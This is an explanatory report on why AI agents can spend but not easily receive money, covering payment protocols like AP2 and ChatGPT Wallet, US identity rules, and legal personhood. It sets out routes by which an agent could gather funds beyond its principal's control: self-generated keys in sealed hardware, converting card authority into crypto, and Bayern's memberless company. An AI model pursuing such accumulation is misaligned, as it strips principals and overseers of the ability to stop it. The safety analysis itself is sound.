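# Why AI agents can spend money more easily than they can earn it, and what that means for autonomous accumulation

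## What does it mean for an AI agent to be able to spend money but not earn it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making a purchase, over several steps without a person directing each one. By 2026 many payment companies had programs that let agents pay for things, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Google, and Stripe jointly with OpenAI. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on identity standards, finds that in all these programs the agent completes a transaction on a user's behalf, with the user's money. The person or company an agent acts for is called its principal.

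This pattern has no obvious place for money going the other way, from a customer to the agent. That matters for AI safety because it affects whether an AI system could receive money, keep it and use it to obtain more, without a person directing the process or being able to stop it. This report calls that autonomous accumulation. Ordinary finance would seem to rule it out if agents can spend but cannot earn, but "cannot earn" can mean several things, and one can be true without the others.

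### A fifty-dollar logo

Suppose Dana, a freelance designer, runs an agent that makes logos. A bakery orders one through her website. The agent draws the logo, delivers it and sends a payment link for $50. The baker pays by card, and the money goes to Dana's bank account. That afternoon the agent buys a $12 typeface for another job, using a card number that Dana's payment app generated for this one purchase. Dana is $38 better off, before fees. The agent has gained no money, because it has no account of its own.

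Every payment has a payer and a payee. When the bakery paid Dana and Dana paid the font shop, the agent did the work both times but was neither payer nor payee. Card networks need to identify both parties. Hood's *Both Sides of the Agent Transaction* gives the example of a coffee shop, where the card identifies the buyer and the terminal identifies a registered legal entity with a merchant number, a category code and a jurisdiction for disputes.

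Dana is the account holder, meaning the person or legal entity that owns the money in an account, regardless of who operates it. Her bank had to verify her identity before opening the account. This check is often called KYC ("know your customer"), and its rules assume the customer is human. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, asks whether the customer would be the agent's deployer or the model provider if an agent controlled the account.

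The bakery's payment also had two stages. The first was authorisation, in which the card issuer approved the payment within seconds and put a hold on the sum. The second is settlement, when the money moves to the payee. Natural, a vendor of agent payments, says a debit card purchase takes one to three business days to clear. Until the payment settles, nobody can use the $50 to buy a typeface.

The number that the agent used at the font shop stood in for Dana's real card. Such a stand-in may be a one-time card or a card token, a substitute credential that works only within set limits. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a product that gives the agent a one-time card or a token, which draws on the cards and bank accounts in the user's wallet. The agent never sees the real card details, and the user can approve each request. Some programs add a mandate, a recorded authorisation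 of what the agent may buy, for how much and until when. These tools control spending and don't give the bakery anywhere to send $50. MoonPay, a crypto payments company, released a vault for agents in July 2026 and advertises it as letting an AI "move money it can never hold".

Blockchains, like card networks and banks, are payment rails, the systems that move money between accounts. They differ in who can use them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists among crypto's characteristic features that anyone can create an account and transfer funds without registration or identification. The paper describes owning a bitcoin as being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. Whoever has the secret key for that address can sign the next message and pass the coin on.

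The bakery would more likely send a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to keep equal in value to a currency, usually the US dollar. It could go to a self-custody wallet, a blockchain account controlled by whoever has its secret key, with no company running it that could refuse a transfer. Or it could go to a hosted wallet, run by a company that can apply limits, screening or identity checks. Some issuers can still freeze tokens held in self-custody. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, two of the main issuers, do so when sanctions authorities ask.

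### Receiving, holding and reinvesting

To accumulate money, an agent must repeatedly get paid, keep the money where it can use it, and spend it on something that brings in more. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as generating revenue, receiving it, storing it and reallocating it to running costs such as model calls, computing and transaction fees. Generating revenue depends on the agent's skill and on demand for its work, while the other steps depend on payment systems.

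The idea predates the current programs. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) discusses a scenario that the economist Tyler Cowen published in 2023, in which one bot creates another without human instruction. With a payment system attached, the new bot could receive payments, pay for its servers and invest in further capabilities.

A break at any step stops the loop. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes a man, Andy, whose agent completed 192 tasks on an online job board in one night. All were accepted, but by morning he had no money he could spend. A different board released his pay, but only to a wallet that could sign a transaction on demand. Andy couldn't collect it because his wallet was an account at a crypto exchange, which held the signing key. In this one case, the agent had done paid work and its owner had a wallet that could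 receive coins, but the loop still failed at the first payment step.

The common arrangements differ in which steps they let the agent carry out.

| Arrangement | Receive | Hold | Reinvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card or checkout program | No: customers pay the principal | No: the balance stays with the principal | The agent can spend what the principal makes available |
| Login to the principal's bank account | Yes, in the principal's name | Yes, in the principal's name | Yes, if the bank tolerates it |
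| Hosted wallet | Yes, where the company offers it | Yes, within the company's limits | Yes, within the company's limits |
| Self-custody wallet | Yes | Yes | Yes, with sellers who take crypto |

Few banks intended the arrangement in the second row. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that by October 2026 some customers had given agents their usernames and passwords, and several large banks were responding with restrictions. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or transact directly on its platforms, though it allows limited read-only access through approved providers. An agent with Dana's password could do nearly everything she can with her account, but it would own none of the money in it.

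Qu and colleagues classify agents by how close they are to supporting themselves financially. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and payment rails, and can stop the agent by revoking its credentials. An agent reaches Level 2 when it can hold and spend funds itself and its expected revenue covers its costs. Access to a card program leaves an agent at Level 1.

### Three meanings of "cannot earn"

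Current agents "cannot hold assets, and cannot receive payments directly", writes Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*. The reason given is that every action an agent takes depends in the end on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Those are different kinds of dependence, and an agent could escape one without escaping the others. So the claim that an agent cannot earn might mean any of these:

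1. *It has no function for receiving money.* The software can reach no account, address or checkout through which a customer could pay.
2. *It has no legal title to money received.* Whatever comes in belongs to someone else.
3. *It has no control that its principal cannot withdraw.* The agent may take in money and use it, but only for as long as the principal allows.

All three are true of Dana's agent on the day of the bakery's order. A few changes to the story pull them apart.

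An agent can control money without having legal title to it. Suppose Dana moves the agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that hides its contents even from the person who deployed the software. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate their own keys inside such hardware, so that nobody else can extract the keys or sign in the agent's place. Suppose the agent also pays for its own hosting, with a provider where Dana has no account. If the bakery now sends 50 stablecoins to the agent's address, Dana cannot take the money back or stop the agent from spending it, but the agent still has no title to it. The technology for this already exists. The same paper cites Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and issue tokens to fund their operation. Usually, however, the principal keeps the owner keys and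 takes the surplus.

If the law changed, an agent could own money without controlling it. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited legal personality for agents, similar in function to that of a company, which would let an agent hold assets and bear duties. Under such a law, the bakery's $50 could belong to the agent. Suppose Dana keeps it in a managed wallet of the sort that The Paypers describes, where the signing keys stay out of the agent's process and an operator can pause or revoke the agent's authority. If she paused that authority, the agent would have received the $50 and would own it, but couldn't spend it.

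Under the same imagined law, an agent could also lack only the ability to receive payments. Dana makes the agent an irrevocable gift of $500 and connects it to software that can only send payments. The agent owns the money, and Dana can't stop it from spending it. But when the bakery asks where to send its $50, the agent has no way to receive the payment.

Two of these cases are fictional because the second meaning currently applies to every agent. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) says that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own or transfer assets. Fagan imagines a company, Parent, Inc., whose software has a general instruction to make a profit. A court might treat the software as Parent's property or as its agent, but the profit would go to Parent either way. The software could not simply incorporate either, because a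 corporation needs legal persons to oversee it. Some American rules let a limited liability company exist for 90 days with no members, but it is uncertain whether it could lawfully continue after that.

The law has more trouble when there is no Parent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that treating an AI as somebody's property fails when nobody can identify a human sponsor. Fagan would generally give such software, if it runs in the cloud, to the first party to access it and take custody. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) acknowledges that it remains open whether the law should one day recognise the agent itself as a person.

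Xu's sentence is partly right, depending on which meaning is used. According to the developer documentation for Base, a blockchain network, an agent with a wallet can hold tokens and receive payments for services. The claim is therefore false under the first meaning for any agent with such a wallet. It is true under the second, and under the third it depends on who has the keys.

For accumulation, title matters least of the three. A thief can spend stolen money without having title to it. Title determines who may go to court to recover the money, but that right is useful only if someone who can hand the money over can be found. In agency law, too, a person can have a right without the means to use it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the rule that a principal's right of control presupposes the capacity to end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. Dana has that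 right in every version of the story, but she has no way to exercise it in the version with the sealed hardware.

### The argument in premises

The argument that connects all this to autonomous accumulation is short:

1. Most payment programs for agents are spend-only. They let an agent draw on its principal's money and give it no account into which others can pay.
2. Autonomous accumulation needs the full loop of receiving, holding and reinvesting.
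3. So an AI system that gathers money for itself must depend on other channels, which in practice means crypto wallets or other people's accounts.

This is an inference from how the programs are designed, and no known author argues it directly. Qu and colleagues come closest. They argue that agents have no natural-person identity, so they face serious difficulty using traditional banking and must rely on cryptocurrency to sustain themselves and replicate. Avalanche's *The AI Agent Payment Problem* similarly argues that agents need blockchain payments because they cannot pass sign-up and identity checks, though Avalanche is a blockchain network with an obvious interest in that answer. If both are right that the obstacle is the agent's lack of an identity, a verified person would still have to own the account even if a card company added a "receive" function.

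The first premise looks sound. Besides the programs the Decentralized Identity Foundation lists, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) names several products from traditional finance that let agents make purchases for consumers. Nobody seems to have made a full count, so "most" is a judgement about the prominent programs. But the premise is too weak to support the "must" in the conclusion, because an AI system needs only one account that can receive money. A single service offering such an account in ordinary currency would be an exception to the argument, however many others are spend-only.

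The second premise has a harder problem, because the agent's work already pays for the agent's purchases, even though the agent has never received any money. The bakery's $50 goes into Dana's account, the agent's one-time card draws on that account, and the typeface helps win the next order. This isn't autonomous accumulation, because Dana can keep the $50 or cancel the card. The spend-only design is a limit in the first sense of "cannot earn", but the conclusion needs a limit in the third sense, and the first limit ensures the third only if the principal is able to step in. Even if she is able to, she may not do it. If Dana never reads her statements, the agent can go on financing its own work for years, although she could stop it at any time.

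## How do card and checkout programs let an agent spend, and what do they leave out?

A shop that gets an order from software can't easily tell whether a customer wants the goods and has agreed to pay for them. Payment companies address this by giving the agent a credential to pay with and asking its principal to approve what it buys. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), whose full specification is public, shows how the two fit together. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, now hosts further work on AP2.

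### One purchase under AP2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the product, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
- The merchant sells the goods.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant.
- The trusted surface is a screen on which the user reads and approves what the agent may do. No language model may run it.

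One company can play several of these roles, and any of them can hand its checks to a contractor.

In AP2, the user grants permission through two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account, and the credential provider and the processor check it. Each mandate can be open, which sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, or closed, which authorises a specific cart at a specific price. Many descriptions of AP2 still use the names from its first version, which had an Intent Mandate for the user's general instructions and a Cart Mandate for the finished cart.

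The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* concern a shopper who wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers and won't be there when the agent buys them. The purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for one pair of the sneakers from one shop, and an open Payment Mandate for up to $200 to the same shop. Both expire after an hour. Both also include the agent's public key, which lets other parties recognise its signature later.
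2. The trusted surface shows these limits to the shopper, who approves them with a fingerprint or a similar check. The surface signs the mandates, and the shopper leaves.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the sneakers at $199.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its secret key. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its text, which would come out differently if anyone changed the text.
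5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the signatures, checks that the price and the shop fall within the shopper's limits, and issues a payment token. The card network may run the same checks.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop, which checks that the hash matches its own checkout and that the cart meets the limits.
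7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.
8. The processor sends a signed Payment Receipt to the agent, the credential provider and the network. The shop sends the agent a signed Checkout Receipt.

A shopper who is present reviews the finished cart and approves the closed mandates directly, so the purchase doesn't need open mandates or the agent's signature. If a shop or credential provider can't tell whether a cart meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the shopper back to decide. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the shopper approved and what the shop agreed to sell.

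The agent's key in AP2 only signs closed mandates, and its signatures have no effect without a matching open mandate from the user. Unlike the key to a self-custody wallet, it can't move money. It stops a thief who copies an open mandate from using it. The key can't authorise anything once the hour is up.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in a web page or message take over a language model. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker and require all validation to run in ordinary, predictable code. An agent could still try to use one open mandate for several carts before anyone notices. The specification makes the shopping agent's own software responsible for preventing this. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

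### When an AI runs the shop

AP2 also lets a language model handle communication for the merchant, the processor or the credential provider. A bakery's shopping agent could order a logo from Dana's agent, negotiate the price and complete the checkout without a person on either side. Dana's agent would seem to have earned the $50, but that depends on whose account receives it.

When software acts as the merchant for a business such as "Dana's Logos", the payment goes to the business. A Payment Mandate in AP2 lists the payee's identifier, name and, optionally, website. The processor already knows where the business banks and sends the money there. AP2 defines a payee as the person or entity meant to receive the funds, and nothing in the merchant role creates an account for the software that performs it.

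AP2 doesn't prohibit an AI from receiving payments. It works with any payment instrument, and its sample code includes a purchase through x402, a protocol for crypto payments. If an AI controlled the wallet that a seller named as its own, AP2's mandates would authorise a payment to it just as they would to anyone else. With cards, the obstacles are outside the protocol. Processors decide whom to accept as merchants, and the law requires financial firms to identify account holders.

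### What the other programs give the agent

Visa Intelligent Commerce gives an agent a token that only that agent can use. According to Visa's developer documentation, the cardholder adds a card through the agent's app, Visa issues the token, and the card's bank may ask for further proof of identity. The cardholder then creates a passkey, a login credential tied to their device. If the passkey setup fails, the agent can't make purchases unless Visa has approved an exception.

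For a purchase, the cardholder approves an instruction with the passkey, and the agent retrieves payment credentials for a specific amount and merchant. Visa checks the agent's request against the cardholder's instruction, and the merchant's charge against the agent's request. The cardholder can change or cancel the instruction later.

Visa also registers agents, but the registrant is a company. The registration form has a setting that marks the applicant as an AI agent, and it requires a legal name, website, city and country. The applicant must also give either a business number, such as a tax identifier, or details of its relationship with an acquirer, the bank that handles card payments for merchants. An agent with no company behind it could not complete the form truthfully.

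Mastercard (2025) launched Agent Pay that April with Agentic Tokens, an extension of the tokens it already used for contactless payments and stored cards. Agents must register and pass verification before they can pay, and consumers decide what an agent may buy. The launch announcement describes how a consumer approves a given purchase less specifically than Visa's documentation does, though it mentions biometric checks on the consumer's device. It also describes a small textile firm whose agent pays a foreign supplier with a token for a virtual corporate card. Fortune (2026) reports a later Mastercard announcement about agents that buy services for businesses, such as an advertising campaign for a coffee shop. In both examples, the agent handles the purchase and the money goes from the business to the supplier.

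In Instant Checkout, the first use of OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, a ChatGPT user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI then passed the payment details securely to the merchant or its payment provider, who collected the money as for any other order. Stripe's Shared Payment Token was the first credential to work this way. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Instant Checkout closed in March 2026 after gaining little adoption, partly because retailers disliked its 4 per cent fee. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* now recommends that sellers who build plugins for ChatGPT take payment on their own websites.

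OpenAI tried again on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet lets dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, make purchases, and at launch it was available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Before every purchase, the user reviews the items, total and chosen card, then approves with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the purchase is charged to the real card linked to the token.

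OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the product as the first wallet that both hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Meta's Muse, which works with Stripe's Link wallet, uses a similar check, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Stripe's own credential for agents is the one-time card or token that Dana's agent used at the font shop.

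The table compares what each program gives the agent and what it asks of the principal.

| Program | What pays for the purchase | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A payment token tied to one checkout | The user approves each cart, or sets limits in advance |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Credentials for one amount and merchant, from an agent-specific token | The cardholder approves an instruction with a passkey |
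| Mastercard Agent Pay | An Agentic Token | The consumer decides what the agent may buy |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Payment details or a token that goes to the merchant's payment provider | The user confirms the order |
| Muse with Stripe Link | A one-time card or token | The user approves the purchase |
| ChatGPT Wallet | A network token with its own card number | The user passes a security check for every purchase |

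### Where sale proceeds, refunds and rewards go

The merchant receives the sale proceeds in all six programs. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, VentureBeat reports, the seller remains the merchant of record, the business responsible for the sale and any returns. Visa's agent tokens, which it calls "pass-through", leave the relationship between merchant and user unchanged. Mastercard's tokens work at merchants that already take cards online. Purchases through Muse and Link or through ChatGPT Wallet pay the shop. Under AP2, the money goes to the payee named in the mandate.

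Refunds are the only ordinary payments that come back to the buyer's side. A card refund normally returns to the card that paid, so the money goes to the cardholder even if the agent used a token. That holds for Visa, Mastercard and ChatGPT Wallet, and for card purchases through AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol. A refund through Link should go back to the card or bank account in the user's wallet. These destinations follow from how tokens work, but the operators give less detail than one might expect. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* notes that merchants keep control of returns. Myle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments* points out that the launch materials don't fully explain refunds or what happens after an agent makes a mistake.

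A refund may not restore the agent's budget. AP2 lets a user set a total budget for repeated payments, and the credential provider adds each approved payment to a running total. The formula for that total doesn't subtract refunds. If Dana's agent spends $150 of a $200 budget and then returns everything it bought, Dana gets her $150 back, but the agent still has only $50 left to spend.

Rewards also belong to the cardholder. OpenAI promises that users keep their existing card rewards, and Mastercard's launch announcement describes rewards and discounts as customer benefits. With Visa, Link and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the money comes from the user's own card or account, so any points should go there too. AP2 lets the agent consider card points when it chooses how to pay, and the agent can use the user's points to cover part of a purchase.

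### Can an agent build up value just by spending?

An agent that can spend money but not receive it could still buy things that last, and so might store value without being paid.

Prepaid credit is the simplest case. Suppose Dana's mandate lets her agent spend money until Friday, and on Thursday the agent buys six months of credit with an online service. Dana can cancel the mandate, but the credit remains. The seller's terms determine what the agent can do with it. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* state that a credit balance is not a bank account, a digital wallet or a stored-value account, and they prohibit selling, giving or transferring credits. Such credit can buy more of the same service and little else. It will usually be in Dana's own account, which she can close.

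Goods are easier to resell, and an agent might buy something for $100 and sell it for $130. If the $130 goes to Dana, the agent has made a profit for her, much as it did with the logo. To keep the profit, the agent would need its own account to receive the money.

Crypto is an exception because the goods are themselves a means of payment. If a seller accepted a card and sent coins to a wallet whose key the agent had, a single purchase would turn the agent's permission to spend into money it could keep. OpenAI's *Commerce Policies* exclude crypto sales from ChatGPT's commerce features. This kind of rule does more to prevent that conversion than a low spending limit, which would only slow it down.

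Of the things an agent can buy, computing matters most for autonomous accumulation, because an AI system can use it without selling anything. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex coding agents could eventually buy extra inference (more running time for an AI model) and other online services, within limits the user sets. Computing gets used up, but its results may last. An agent could spend $200 on computing to write a program that makes all its later work cheaper, and cancelling the mandate would not undo that. A server it had rented might also keep running until the end of the month.

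Spending authority can leave an agent with useful things, and possibly make it better at its job, but it doesn't give the agent a source of funds that its principal can't shut off. Someone must still pay next month's bill, either with the principal's money or with money from customers, which someone has to receive first.

### A $200 weekly limit that nobody revokes

How much could a careless principal lose? Suppose Dana signs a Payment Mandate for one payment a week of up to $200, for design supplies, and then forgets about it. AP2 supports this arrangement directly, with a setting for weekly payments and another for the maximum amount. After 26 weeks, the agent can have spent at most

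26 × $200 = $5,200.

After *n* weeks the maximum is $200 × *n*, so it grows by the same amount each week. If the agent spends $50 one week, the other $150 doesn't carry over, because the $200 limit applies to each payment. The $5,200 maximum after 26 weeks is how much Dana has at risk, not how much she loses or the agent gains, and she has lost nothing if every purchase was a typeface she needed.

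If an agent could instead save $200 a week and earn 5 percent a week on the balance, an invented and very generous rate, it would have about $10,200 right after the 26th payment and about $46,600 after the 52nd. By then the forgotten mandate would have allowed $10,400 of spending. The difference comes from returns, including returns on earlier returns. Nothing the agent buys under the mandate raises next week's limit.

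A fixed limit also constrains an agent whose work pays for its own purchases. If the agent's logos bring in $1,000 a week, Dana's bank balance grows, but the agent can still spend only $200. Its budget will grow with its earnings only if Dana raises the limit, signs another mandate, or has set up something that does either automatically.

The calculation depends on settings that AP2 makes optional. Dana could have capped the number of payments at ten, which would have limited the total to $2,000, or set a budget of $1,000, which the agent would have used up in five weeks at the full rate. She could also have given the mandate an expiry date. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time for its task, but doesn't require one. Without any of these limits, the agent can keep spending up to $200 a week after week 26. Each budget also covers only one mandate.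 If Dana has signed mandates for five projects at $200 a week each, she has $1,000 a week at risk, and AP2 doesn't check the combined total.

### What the limits catch and what they miss

The checks are good at catching a purchase that departs from its instructions. If a malicious web page persuades Dana's agent to send $900 to an unknown shop, the credential provider can see that the amount and the payee are wrong without trusting the agent. Visa's comparisons would also catch this. WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* lists spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants among the safeguards for Visa payments in ChatGPT. Sellers can also refuse purchases by agents, and Engadget names Delta, United and Amazon among the companies that ban them.

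A bad purchase within the limits passes all of these checks. The code can check that a $190 typeface comes from an approved shop and costs less than $200, but not whether Dana needed a typeface or whether the agent bought a nearly identical one last week. The AP2 documentation acknowledges that when injected text leads an agent to make poor choices, the limits only cap the damage.

Someone therefore has to review what the agent buys, and the programs differ mainly in when that happens. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user approves each purchase, which works as long as they read the screen before using the fingerprint sensor. With an open mandate under AP2, the user approves once at the start, when they know least about what the agent will find. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026), OpenAI also expects to let users eventually approve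 purchases in advance by setting a spending cap, a category of goods or a time period.

After that first approval, the principal's main protection is remembering that the mandate exists. AP2 recommends, but does not require, that the shopping agent's developer provide a way to manage active mandates and notify the user even about purchases that need no further approval. This leaves the list of open permissions with the developer whose software uses them, so Dana has to look first in the agent's own app to find out what it may still spend.

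## Why does receiving money require a verified person or company?

When Dana's agent bought the typeface, it used a one-time card number that drew on her existing bank account. The bank had checked her identity years earlier, so it had no new customer to check. Receiving the bakery's $50 for the agent would require a new account, and the bank would have to find out whose it was.

### One customer, ten card numbers

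In the United States, this duty comes from the Customer Identification Program rule of 2003. The version for banks is *§ 1020.220 Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, such as a taxpayer number. If the customer is an individual, it must also obtain their date of birth. It must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, for example from a passport or a company's articles of incorporation. The bank also needs procedures for refusing or closing an account when it can't tell who the customer is.

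A credit card counts as an account. *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, which contains regulators' answers to banks' questions, makes the bank that issues a card responsible for identifying the person who receives it, because that bank is extending the credit. The guidance comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that runs the rules against money laundering.

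A bank doesn't have to repeat the identity check for someone it already knows. FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* excludes a person with an existing account, provided the bank reasonably believes it knows who that person is. Dana could therefore give ten agents ten card numbers, and her bank would still have one customer. The bank only needs to know whether Dana authorised each agent to pay, which mandates, passkeys and tokens are meant to show.

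The duty to identify customers applies when someone opens an account, so being paid doesn't trigger it by itself. The same definitions count any "formal banking relationship" as an account, including a deposit account or a loan, but exclude one-off services such as cashing a cheque. Somebody could cash a $50 cheque without becoming a customer under these definitions, although other record-keeping rules might apply. To keep the $50 and spend it later, an agent needs an account.

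### If the agent filled in the application

If Dana's AI agent applies for a bank account on her behalf, the customer is Dana. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, requires a bank to identify the person for whom an agent opens an account. "Agent" here has its legal meaning, a person or firm acting for another, but a bank would have even less reason to treat Dana's software as its customer.

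Dana could instead open an account for the agent to use. When an individual opens an account for someone without legal capacity, such as a minor, or for an entity that isn't a legal person, such as a civic club, that individual is the customer. An AI agent might count as such an entity, or it might just be Dana's software, but either way the account is in her name.

An AI agent applying for an account on its own behalf wouldn't qualify as a customer, because the regulations define a customer as "a person that opens a new account". "Person" includes companies, trusts, associations and anything else the law recognises as a legal personality, which currently excludes AI agents. If the law came to recognise them, the existing definition might cover them without amendment.

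Eligibility for an account doesn't depend on competence. FinCEN describes a bank that sends staff to elementary schools so pupils can open savings accounts. Each pupil is a customer, and the bank may verify a child's identity by asking the teacher. So a seven-year-old can have an account in her own name, but a program that runs a company's whole budget can't. All these rules predate AI agents, however, and a regulator could still interpret them differently.

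### The people behind a company

A company can be a customer, so an agent might try to get an account through one. Before May 2018, US banks didn't have to know who owned the companies they served, and FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) says this let criminals and kleptocrats use the financial system anonymously.

*§ 1010.230 Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, in the eCFR, is the rule FinCEN issued in 2016 to stop them. It requires a bank to identify each individual, "if any", who owns at least 25 percent of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it. A company with no owners, or with five who hold 20 percent each, has nobody to name under the ownership test, but it must still name a human who runs it. The individual who opens the account must also certify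 that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge.

Some accounts are exempt from the requirement to identify a company's owners because they only finance a particular kind of purchase, such as postage, insurance premiums or equipment, and the bank pays the seller directly. The exemptions don't cover accounts the company can use to make payments to third parties or receive payments from them. If a cash refund is possible, the bank must identify the owners by the time the refund is made. The concern was money laundering, but the card programs for agents make a similar distinction. Money that can go only to a known seller for a known purpose needs less checking than an account that anyone can pay into.

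Two easily confused duties changed in 2026. One was a company's duty to report its owners to the government. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that US companies no longer have this duty and that FinCEN will delete what US persons had already reported. The change took effect on 14 August, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues.

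The other is the bank's duty to identify its customer's owners, which remains in a lighter form. Before February 2026, banks had to do this for every new account. Since then, FinCEN has let them do it only when a company opens its first account with them, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. A proposal published on 19 November would make the change permanent. It is not yet in force, and the 2016 rule, as modified in February, still applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and a final rule would take effect 90 days after publication. The proposal would also let banks get the owners' details from an outside vendor, though an individual would still have to certify them. The tests for ownership and control would stay the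 same, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*.

An AI system that runs a company's finances might therefore find the second account much easier to open than the first. Even the first check may not establish who owns or controls the company. As National Law Review explains, a bank verifies a person's identity but may accept the company's word that this person really owns or controls it, unless the bank has reason for doubt.

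In the European Union too, a company with no human owners would need human managers to open a bank account. Under the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, banks must identify their customers and the people who ultimately own or control them. If a bank can find no such person, it must identify the company's senior managers instead. In July 2027, a regulation that applies directly in every member state will replace most of these rules, but banks will still have to identify senior managers when they can find no owner.

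### Why card processors vet the seller

Taking card payments involves a further check, because accepting a merchant is a form of lending on which the processor can lose money. When the bakery pays Dana by card, her acquirer usually passes on the $50 within days, but the baker can often dispute the payment for up to 120 days under the card networks' rules. If he wins, the acquirer returns the money and recovers it from Dana. If Dana has emptied her account and disappeared, the acquirer or the processor working with it takes the loss.

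Suppose a fake logo shop takes $20,000 in orders, collects the money and disappears. If the acquirer keeps 1 percent of each sale (an invented but plausible rate), it has earned $200 from the shop and now owes $20,000 in refunds. It needs about $2 million of honest sales to recover the loss. Processors therefore want to know who owns a business, what it sells and how long its customers wait for delivery, and they may hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue.

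Mastercard also keeps a list, called MATCH, of merchants that acquirers have dropped. It includes the owners' names, so a fraudster can't easily come back with a new shop name. Anyone can copy and rename a program in seconds, so a list of agents would be of little use, and the processor needs to know the person or company behind the agent.

On the buyer's side, the risk is that an agent will spend too much or buy the wrong thing, but the card issuer already knows whom to bill.

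### Can software be a party to a contract?

A seller also makes promises, and somebody has to be answerable if the logo never arrives. The law gives property and contractual rights to humans and to bodies, such as companies, that it treats as persons. They can sue, be sued and pay damages from what they own. A program is itself property. Even if the bakery could win a judgment against Dana's software, the software would own nothing to pay it with.

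Programs can still make contracts on people's behalf. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which are programs or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without an individual reviewing each step. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. If the bakery's agent orders a logo from Dana's agent, the contract is between the bakery and Dana.

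The official comments on UETA describe an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. The drafters considered that programs might one day act autonomously rather than just automatically, and left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000, which also covers New York, recognises contracts made through electronic agents as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract.

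Contract law applies equally to buying and selling. Dana's agent can bind her to deliver a logo just as it can bind her to pay for a typeface. Contract law explains why the agent itself can't be the seller, but the extra obstacles to getting paid come from having to open an account and be accepted as a merchant.

### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American company law already offers software something close to legal personality. His 2015 article *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* sets out a method that uses a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business whose owners are called members:

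1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rules, under which the company will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers the program, and any equipment it runs on, to the company.
4. The person withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The program still isn't a legal person, but the company is, so the company can own money, make contracts and go to court. The program determines how it does so. If Dana did this with her logo business, the bakery's $50 would belong to a company that no human owned.

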